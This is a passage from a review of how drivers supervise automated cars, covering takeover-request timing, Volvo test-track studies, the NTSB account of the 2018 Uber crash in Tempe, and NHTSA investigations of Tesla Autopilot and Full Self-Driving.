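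They also argue that a time budget can be too long. A driver who looks up and finds nothing wrong may treat the request as a false alarm, so they expect results to improve as the budget grows and then to decline slowly. They present this as a hypothesis and set out how to test it. There is little evidence for the decline. Older drivers in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15, while another study tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 acceptable because its criteria included efficiency as well as safety.

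The true buffer could also be longer than 6 seconds. The review lists the time budgets tested and recommended in eleven experiments, and in eight of them the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. Finding that 7 seconds works better than 4, for example, does not show that 7 is enough.

Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, tested time budgets of 4, 8 and 12 seconds for taking back control with 37 people in a simulator. With another 29, they compared a warning on the windscreen with one on a tablet beside the wheel. They recommend a longer budget and the windscreen display for handoffs without a hazard in complex surroundings, and a shorter budget and the tablet for hazards in simple surroundings. A car can give the longer budget when it knows about the handoff in advance, for example from a map. When a hazard appears suddenly, the distance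 to it limits the time available.

Other researchers try to predict whether the driver is ready. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) measured drivers' heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity in a simulator while they had no other task, held a conversation or performed a memory task. The drivers then faced either a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle. The type of hazard affected the takeover most, with manoeuvres taking longer and varying more for the pedestrian than for the crashed vehicle. The secondary tasks had less effect on how people handled the car, and the bodily signals showed a less consistent pattern.

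Monitoring the driver is not enough to estimate readiness, because the same driver may be ready for a stationary wreck but not for someone stepping into the road. To judge whether the driver has enough time, the system would also need to identify the hazard. In many handoffs it can't, because it requested the handoff after failing to interpret the scene.

Monitoring the driver is still useful. In the public-road experiment, drivers' responses to a takeover request were more strongly related to where they were looking when it came than to how many requests they had already practised. A camera in the car can measure where the driver is looking.

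A simpler approach is to ask the driver to watch the road before it is clear whether she will have to take over. Lu tested this with 41 people in a simulator. The car asked the driver to watch the road 12 seconds before each pedestrian crossing, and if pedestrians crossed, it sent a takeover request 5 seconds before it would reach them. The car can send the earlier message without detecting a pedestrian, because a detailed map shows where the crossings are. Compared with the takeover request alone, adding this message got drivers to look at the road and improved their takeovers. Drivers also reported a lower workload and more trust in the car. The software pilot in the drone experiments failed to send this kind of unprompted information.

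### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

All of these experiments assume the car will issue a request, but a Level 2 car may give no warning of an obstacle it can't detect. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) used three test-track experiments with 106 drivers to test whether attentive drivers would act unprompted. The main result comes from 76 of the 106.

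In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), drivers supervised a Volvo that steered and controlled its own speed almost perfectly for half an hour, again with a hidden driver in the back. They followed another car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. Sixteen drivers received written instructions and 60 had classroom training. The experimenters told them to supervise at all times and gave examples of situations the car could not handle, including objects in the lane. A person in the back seat watched their eyes on video and triggered a warning if they looked away for too long or too often. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

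After 30 minutes, the road led over a crest, and a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag, came into view about 200 metres ahead. The car in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane when the Volvo was about 3 seconds from the object. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. None of them braked, and about half never began to steer. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference, since 9 of the 30 drivers with that rule crashed, as did 12 of the 46 without it.

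Interviews and questionnaires suggested why some drivers crashed. In a follow-up analysis by Gustavsson and colleagues (2018), 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, even though the experimenters had told them it could not. About 77 per cent said they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised too late.

The timings support this account. Pipkorn and colleagues grouped the drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. All 21 crashes happened among the 46 drivers with high trust, and none among the 26 with low trust or the 4 in between. High-trust and low-trust drivers both first showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, so they seem to have noticed it at about the same time. But the low-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the high-trust drivers only 1.1 seconds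 before, or about 37 and 21 metres away at 70 kilometres an hour.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the drivers' predictions explain the difference. An obstacle appears to grow faster as a car approaches it, and someone driving by hand brakes or steers when this growth becomes alarming. A driver who believes the car is about to brake will tolerate more of it. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't measure predictions directly. The drivers also rated their trust after they had crashed or avoided the object, so the outcome may have affected their answers. Trust can't be the whole explanation, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object.

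Of the four questions about a driver and a car, the driver's knowledge of the road contributed least to the problem. The car did not detect the object. A human observer monitored the driver's eyes and hands, but this could not reveal what the driver expected. The driver was also wrong about what the car would do. Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the system only assists an active driver. The second option is hard, because telling people about the system's limits in training was not enough to outweigh half an hour of nearly perfect driving.

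Tivesten and colleagues (2019) analysed the same drives for warning signs in the half-hour before the obstacle. Drivers were more likely to crash if they had looked at the road ahead relatively little, had kept their gaze unusually fixed on it, or had been slow to respond to reminders. Looking at the road relatively little was the most common of these signs, found in 70 per cent of those who crashed. A monitoring system might therefore detect some at-risk drivers from their behaviour over a whole journey, even if it can't from where they are looking just before a crash.

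### The same obstacle after a request

The test-track timings early in this section come from a repeat of this experiment that added a takeover request. Pipkorn and colleagues used the same track, manoeuvre and inflatable car as the obstacle, but let participants read or use a tablet while the car drove. The request came 9 seconds before the obstacle for 17 people and 18 seconds before it for 16. Another 15 steered throughout and had only adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front.

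Nobody crashed. Compared with the cruise-control group, drivers given the 18-second request steered around the obstacle more gently, with lower sideways forces, and those given the 9-second request steered somewhat more sharply. The 18-second group steered most gently of all. So people who had been free to ignore the road did better than the supervisors who had watched it. They received a request warning that the car was about to stop driving, then a voice instruction to drive, so they had no reason to wait for the car to brake.

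Only 33 people received a request, so a true crash rate of up to about 9 per cent could still have produced no crashes. Even that rate is well below the earlier 28 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. A more serious limitation is that the experimenters knew where the obstacle was. A real car can issue a request 9 seconds ahead, and so correct a driver's mistaken expectation about the car, only if its sensors or map reveal the problem by then. In the original experiment, the system could not detect the object.

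### Simulators and volunteers

These results also suggest that simulator studies have overstated some of the harm from automation. Pipkorn notes in her thesis that most of them ask the driver to take over at the moment the obstacle appears. Someone already driving can respond at once, but someone using automation must first look up, find the wheel and take control. These drivers then brake later and harder, and researchers may attribute this to poor awareness when it is partly due to a lack of time. When the request came before the obstacle appeared, drivers on the test track handled the obstacle about as well as those in the comparison group.

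Many simulators also reproduce a car's motion poorly or not at all, and nobody can get hurt in them, so people may take more risks. Pipkorn reads earlier validation studies as showing that simulators can identify which of two conditions is worse, but that their absolute figures may not hold on a real road. Regulators need those absolute figures to set a time budget in seconds.

Experiments in real cars have different limitations. The participants in Pipkorn's studies all worked for Volvo, although not on automated driving. They knew that they were in an experiment, shared the car with a researcher and practised taking over before they started. On the public road, each stretch of automated driving lasted only four to six minutes. In the nine-scenario simulator experiment, the request to take over came within a minute of the start of each scenario, so participants had no time to forget that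 it was coming.

Most of these conditions probably make people more alert than they would be in their own cars. An owner who uses driver assistance every day also has much longer than half an hour to come to expect the car to brake.

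## The Uber test car that did not tell its operator what it had detected

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator who was supposed to supervise the car and take over in an emergency, got an audible alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

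The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the fullest account of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The agency investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign blame or liability.

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, could drive itself around a mapped 18-kilometre loop, handling turns, lane changes and traffic lights. Because the system was still in development, Uber required the operator to watch the road throughout, with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Her job was much like that of a driver supervising a Level 2 car.

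### Changing labels

Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 72 kilometres an hour. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
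| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
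| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around her; the car suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the alert sounds and the car plans to slow gently |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from the usual goal of that type of object. A vehicle in a lane, for example, usually follows the lane. But whenever the software changed an object's label, it discarded the object's past positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software treated Herzberg as standing still while she walked towards the car's path. When a label lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would, and neither prediction put her in front of the car.

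The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. Uber's engineers had not included crossing the road among the possible goals the software considered for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it could predict a crossing only if it kept tracking someone under the same label. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

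### One second without braking

The software did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than about 0.7 g, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. Because the company worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, it programmed the car to delay braking for one second while the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. The car gave no signal when that second began.

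If the hazard remained afterwards, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* and some other early coverage quoted the NTSB's preliminary finding that the system "is not designed to alert the operator", but the final report describes an alert that came too late to be useful.

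Removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the collision, because Uber's settings also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car braking within those limits, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would still have hit Herzberg at 50 to 55 kilometres an hour instead of 63. The car lost more time in the preceding four seconds, when the software tracked her but did not predict that she would cross.

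### What the operator was looking at

A camera facing the driver's seat recorded where Vasquez was looking. She spent 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap before the crash on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final look began about 6 seconds before the impact and lasted 5 seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds after.

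Vasquez was not looking at the road, but what she was looking at is disputed. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a messaging app for Uber employees, according to Fox News' *Uber driver behind wheel fatal self driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* (2023).

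KTNV's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that the operator told police Herzberg "came out of nowhere". The forward-facing video seems to support her, because Herzberg appears in it only about 2 seconds before the impact. But nothing blocked the view, and NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was much better than the video suggests.

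The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. This estimate is cautious because it subtracts the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. The car could have stopped within about 21 metres, which it would have covered in 1.1 seconds at its original speed, so only 1.1 seconds needed to be subtracted.

### The safeguards that Uber had removed

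Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and the other beside them with a laptop, noting anything unusual. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB pointed out that the second person could also have spotted hazards and reminded the first to watch the road. The remaining operator occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

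Uber could have checked on its operators by watching the videos but rarely did. It had reason to look more often, since its reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez, who had completed the loop 73 times and received a performance award.

The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own systems switched on. The warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 cases and hit her at less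 than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but when the British organisation Thatcham Research tested a standard XC90 on a track, the car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

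The board called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Dekker and Hollnagel would probably object to that label. The gaze record is better evidence because it shows what information she lacked and when.

### Who took the blame

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, The Independent reported. KTNV reported that the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Green stresses in *Death By Uber 1* that she faced charges while Uber escaped all liability.

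*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) described this pattern before Vasquez's case was decided. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, which protects the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's earlier examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who had to act on confusing information from automated systems. In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible.

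Vasquez was the only person who could have stopped the car in its last few seconds, and she probably would have had time if she had been watching. That makes it hard to agree with some critics that the blame fell on the person least able to prevent the crash. But Uber had months to keep the second operator, review the videos or solve the radar problem, which it did solve after the crash. A stronger objection is that the criminal case dealt with the final failure and left out the decisions that made it likely.

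### What the car could have shared

The car's software located Herzberg fairly accurately but could not reliably identify her or predict her path. Vasquez did not know Herzberg was there. The software could not detect that Vasquez was looking down, because the camera only recorded her, yet its one-second delay relied on her being ready. Vasquez also did not know that the software was struggling to identify something in the next lane, because the tablet showed only the route and the car's own movement.

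Even uncertain information would have been useful to the operator, because it would have given her a reason to look up. The software did not need to decide between a vehicle and a bicycle, since she could have seen for herself.

In the simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers who had 5 seconds to take over did so after 2.1 seconds on average. If Vasquez had responded that quickly to a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, when Volvo's system would have sounded, she would have had 0.4 seconds left. That is too little time to stop, although slowing down might have given Herzberg time to get clear. A warning at 3.8 seconds, when the label began to alternate, would have left 1.7 seconds, which is enough to stop. But the software was not predicting a collision at that point, so a warning that early would have had to be based on its uncertainty about the object.

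### Chen's model of transparency

The best-known model of this kind of sharing, or transparency, is in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from Jessie Chen's group at the US Army Research Laboratory. The model's three levels roughly follow Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The table applies the model to the Uber car 2.5 seconds before impact.

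| Level | What the machine shows | What the Uber car could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, actions and plans | Staying in the right-hand lane and slowing for a right turn |
| 2 | Its reasoning | The object on the left is a bicycle, and bicycles usually follow their lane |
| 3 | Its projection of what will happen, and how uncertain that is | The bicycle will stay in the left lane; low confidence, because the label keeps changing |

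Level 2 information would have revealed the mistake to anyone looking at the road, because Herzberg was walking across the lane. Level 3 information would have shown that the prediction was uncertain. Software has to measure uncertainty before it can display it, but in this case even a count of recent label changes would have given a rough estimate.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues tested the model in simulations of military work, including one with a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. They report that people consistently performed better as the machines became more transparent, and considered them more trustworthy. The results are encouraging for people who have time to read a display, but nobody could read three lines of text and brake within 2.5 seconds. A car would have to reduce the same content to something like a marker on the windscreen or a sound from the left.

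### Vibrations that describe the road ahead

A vibration can reach someone whose eyes and ears are busy. Pandey (2021) tested this in *Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis at Rice University. Participants sat at a mock-up of a driving simulator and played Fruit Ninja, a phone game, while watching recorded drives presented as those of a Level 4 car. Half wore an armband with two small vibrating motors. Five vibration patterns stood for an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road, and each came 25 seconds before the car reached the scene.

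Pandey questioned participants either during a pause in the drive or at the end of it, using SAGAT, the freeze method described earlier. The analysis covered 134 people.

| Average result | With vibrations | Without vibrations |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes identified, out of 5 | 4.33 | 3.25 |
| Looks at the road | 36 | 134 |
| Games played | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Game score | 120 | 109 |

People with the armband knew more about what was coming, and there was no sign that it harmed their play. They did not find it disruptive, and the difference in game scores could easily be due to chance. They were better at identifying scenes even though their screens went blank 20 seconds before each one, so they had to rely on the vibration. The others could look at the screen until a second before the car reacted.

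The vibrations helped less with deeper understanding. On questions about what would happen next, they made a clear difference only for the closed road. They also gave no clear benefit for roadworks, probably because people confused the roadworks pattern with the one for an animal. In the roadworks example, a driver who made this mistake might look for a deer and miss the van.

The experiment mainly shows that people can learn five vibration patterns in ten minutes and remember them shortly afterward while playing a game. The participants never had to take control, so it is unclear whether the armband would have improved a handoff. The vibrations always gave correct information, whereas the Uber car would have had to signal that it could not identify what it had detected.

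### False alarms, distraction and unearned trust

A car that warned its operator about every uncertain object would give many warnings about harmless ones. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times. If the software had flagged ten uncertain objects per lap, it would have produced half a million warnings, and operators would have learned to ignore them long before Herzberg crossed the road. Uber introduced the one-second delay to deal with false alarms in braking. But a false warning is far less dangerous than a false emergency stop, so a company can reasonably set a lower threshold for warning the operator than for braking.

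The warning can also become stronger as the risk grows. Pandey cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2004) in which drivers trusted graded alerts more than alerts that came on only above a fixed threshold, and found a vibrating seat less annoying than a sound. In Tempe, a graded system might have started with a faint vibration when the label first changed and made it much stronger as the car got closer.

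Displays draw drivers' attention away from the road, as the dashboard message did in the Gothenburg experiment. A detailed picture of everything the software had detected could distract a driver for much longer. A vibration or a sound from the direction of the hazard lets the driver keep watching the road, but conveys much less information.

Unearned trust is a harder problem. Pandey's participants looked at the road about once every 7 seconds without the armband and about once every 26 seconds with it. Looking less often is a benefit if the car can handle whatever happens, but it could be dangerous for an operator whose job is to catch the software's mistakes, because the software can warn only about things it has detected. If warnings are usually reliable, people may start to treat silence as evidence that the road is clear. Showing the software's uncertainty should reduce this risk, but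 it cannot help when the software is confidently wrong or has missed the object.

### Explaining a crash afterwards

The Uber car recorded far more than it displayed. Investigators could establish how the software had classified Herzberg at each moment, what path it had predicted for her and why it did not brake. The NTSB published its report 20 months after the crash. This kind of record is sometimes called transparency too, but it is meant for engineers, regulators and courts, and has to be complete and accurate enough for them to find the cause. A live display can leave out nearly all of that detail, as long as it gets the driver to look in the right place in time.

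The explanation led Uber to change the software so that it kept an object's past positions when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision, and kept Volvo's warning and braking systems switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

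When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber again put two people in each car. It also added a camera system that sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. The chime depended only on where the operator was looking, so it sounded the same whether the road ahead was empty or someone was crossing it.

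## Tesla's driver assistance and drivers who stop watching the road

Uber paid its test operator to watch the road. Owners of Level 2 cars must also watch it, usually without training or an employer who could check video of their driving. Tesla's cars provide the longest public record of how well owners do this, because the company sold the technology early and widely and US agencies have investigated its crashes since 2016.

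Tesla has offered two systems. Autopilot, released in October 2015, combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights. Both are Level 2 systems, although the name "Full Self-Driving" suggests a higher level of automation.

Unlike the NTSB, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety and can order recalls.

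### A hand on the wheel

For about its first five years, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring torque, the slight twisting force a hand puts on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none for long enough, the car showed a message, then sounded a chime, and eventually slowed to a stop. Three fatal crashes showed that torque was a poor measure of whether drivers were paying attention.

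On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, Joshua Brown's Model S hit a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. The car was travelling at 119 kilometres an hour, and neither Brown nor the car braked. The NTSB found that Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and that the sensor had detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The car gave seven visual warnings, six of which were followed by a chime. Each time he touched the wheel, the warning stopped and the car drove on. NHTSA estimated that the trailer should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds before the crash.

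On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang's Model X steered out of its lane at a motorway exit in Mountain View, California, sped up and hit a concrete divider whose crash cushion was already damaged. A game was active on his phone, and the NTSB concluded that it had probably distracted him. Yet the steering wheel sensor detected his hands for 34 of the last 60 seconds before the crash. It did not detect them in the final six seconds, but that was too short a lapse to trigger a warning.

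In Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, Jeremy Banner switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before his Model 3 hit another crossing tractor-trailer. The torque sensor registered no hands on the wheel for most of that time. Even a perfect sensor would have made little difference unless Tesla had set it to respond within a few seconds.

After the Williston crash, the NTSB called steering-wheel torque "a poor surrogate" for engagement, since driving is mainly a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking up. Conversely, a driver who watches the road with her hands resting lightly on the wheel may produce too little torque and get a reminder she does not need. The sensor is also easy to fool, and some owners did so by hanging a weight on the wheel.

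In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better way of sensing whether drivers were engaged. By the time it reported on the Mountain View crash in 2020, all but Tesla had replied. NHTSA had closed its own investigation of the Williston crash without identifying a defect trend, and noted that Tesla now locked drivers out of Autopilot for the rest of a drive if they ignored its warnings.

### What drivers do with the spare attention

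Crashes are rare, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT recorded Tesla owners on their normal motorway trips and analysed 290 occasions when the driver switched Autopilot off in a non-emergency. Their 2021 paper, *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior Around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements*, compares where drivers looked before and after they switched it off.

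Drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on. They made fewer driving-related glances, such as mirror checks, and looked more often at their laps and the centre screen. Of the non-driving glances down or to the screen, 22 per cent lasted over two seconds. Drivers did not compensate by looking at the road for longer in between. Each comparison covers the same person on the same stretch of road, so easier traffic can't explain much of the difference. But a driver who is about to take over may already be behaving unusually, so the figures may not apply to the middle of a long Autopilot drive.

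Drivers' habits also change with practice. In a study published in 2021, Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, lent cars to 20 people in Massachusetts for four weeks. Ten of them drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system. By the end of the month, these ten drivers were more than twice as likely to be using a phone or have their hands off the wheel as at the start.

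Reagan and colleagues reported in 2025 on 14 people who were new to Autopilot and used it for a month. Over about 19,600 kilometres with the system on, their cars issued 3,858 attention warnings, or roughly one every 5 kilometres. For about half of the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough.

The drivers soon learned to respond to the warnings without paying more attention to the road. Warnings that escalated beyond the first reminder fell by nearly two-thirds during the month. Over the same weeks, video showed that the drivers became more likely to be looking away or doing something else around the time of a warning, and that they took their hands off the wheel again sooner afterwards. Fourteen people is a small group, but the result fits the Williston crash, where touching the wheel allowed the driver to go several more minutes without supervision.

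### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

In August 2021 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit vehicles at scenes where police, fire or ambulance crews were already working. According to the Reuters story *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall* in Lincoln Daily News, drivers could have seen these scenes for an average of 8 seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for most drivers to take over.

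The agency widened the investigation in 2022 and eventually reviewed 956 crashes, closing the case in April 2024 with NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It set aside about half of them, because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal.
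- In 145, the car lost grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road.
- In 111, the driver seems to have switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road or its lane.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could work this out.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
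|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Among 135 crashes with usable data, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 per cent steered that late or not at all.

NHTSA concluded that these drivers were not sufficiently engaged, which is surely true of many. But a late reaction does not prove that a driver was looking away. On the Volvo test track, 21 drivers hit an object they were looking at, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. Crash data alone can't tell apart a driver who never saw a stopped fire engine and one who saw it and waited for Autopilot to brake. The figures also don't show how often drivers fail, because NHTSA had no count of the times they noticed a hazard and intervened.

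Drivers crashed while passing Tesla's checks for engagement, which is the finding most directly relevant to torque monitoring.

Accidental switch-offs are a different kind of failure, in which the driver doesn't know the car's state. Better eyesight wouldn't prevent them. Turning the wheel firmly cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed and stopped steering. In the group that NHTSA studied in most detail, 43 of 55 such cars crashed within 5 seconds. The torque check may have made the mistake more likely, since it trained people to tug at the wheel and a slightly harder tug turned Autosteer off.

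Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, while rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer briefly and then resumed by themselves. The agency thought Autopilot's behavior could discourage people from taking part in the driving. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a capable system with weak checks on the driver, and criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. California's motor vehicle department made a similar complaint about Tesla's advertising, and by February 2026 the company had stopped using the name in its marketing there.

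### The recall and the camera

Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. The remedy was a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. The update made the warnings more prominent and, according to the news site Teslarati, added checks when a driver switched on Autosteer, used it away from motorways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would temporarily lose access to Autosteer.

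By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update worked, on the same day it closed its earlier investigation. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that at least 20 updated cars had crashed by May 2024. We can't tell whether that was an improvement without knowing how far the updated cars had driven. NHTSA's own tests are more informative. With the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The recall therefore seems not to have made cars any quicker to detect an inattentive driver when they rely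 on steering-wheel torque, as many older Teslas must because they have no cabin camera.

In May 2021, Tesla began using the camera above the rearview mirror to monitor drivers using Autopilot. In newer cars, the camera can detect whether a driver is looking down at a phone, which a torque sensor cannot. In 2024, Tesla stopped routinely requiring drivers to apply torque to the steering wheel during FSD, as long as the camera had a clear view of their eyes.

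This removes the unnecessary reminders that attentive drivers disliked, but it makes the camera's accuracy and how much inattention Tesla tolerates far more important. In December 2025 the chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the latest FSD would let drivers text "depending on context of surrounding traffic", although most US states ban texting at the wheel. Such a rule assumes that the car can detect when it needs supervision, but a Level 2 system relies on the driver for the cases in which it can't.

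### The Benavides verdict

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 100 kilometres an hour, crossed a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

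Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed, and he admitted he was not watching the road. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had let him use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for, had monitored him poorly and had encouraged him to expect too much from it. McGee testified that he had thought the car would help him if he made a mistake.

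In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the responsibility on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla, which had won earlier jury trials over Autopilot in California, said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

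The jury divided the blame between the person at the wheel and the company that designed that person's role, which the criminal case in Tempe could not do. It did not find that Autopilot malfunctioned in any ordinary sense. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, so the case is a poor guide to what would have happened if he had only looked away.

### Federal investigations into Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's inquiries have since shifted from Autopilot to FSD. The one most relevant to handoffs examines FSD collisions in glare, fog and airborne dust. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, and wrote software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the inquiry to the stage that usually precedes a recall decision (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The inquiry covered an estimated 2.4 million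 cars.

By then, the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those it reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its visibility was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers described further crashes that followed the same pattern, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

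This is harder than alerting the driver when the car reaches a known limit, because the software has to detect that a camera's picture is bad before it can warn the driver. In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA said drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for intervening, though a driver squinting into a low sun might guess that the cameras are impaired too.

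NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened a separate inquiry into traffic offences in October 2025, covering about 2.9 million cars. The agency started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2025). In six reports, a Tesla drove through a red light and then crashed in the junction. If the car slows for the light and then sets off again, the supervising driver has little time to notice that it is moving, realise that it should not be, and brake before it reaches the crossing traffic.

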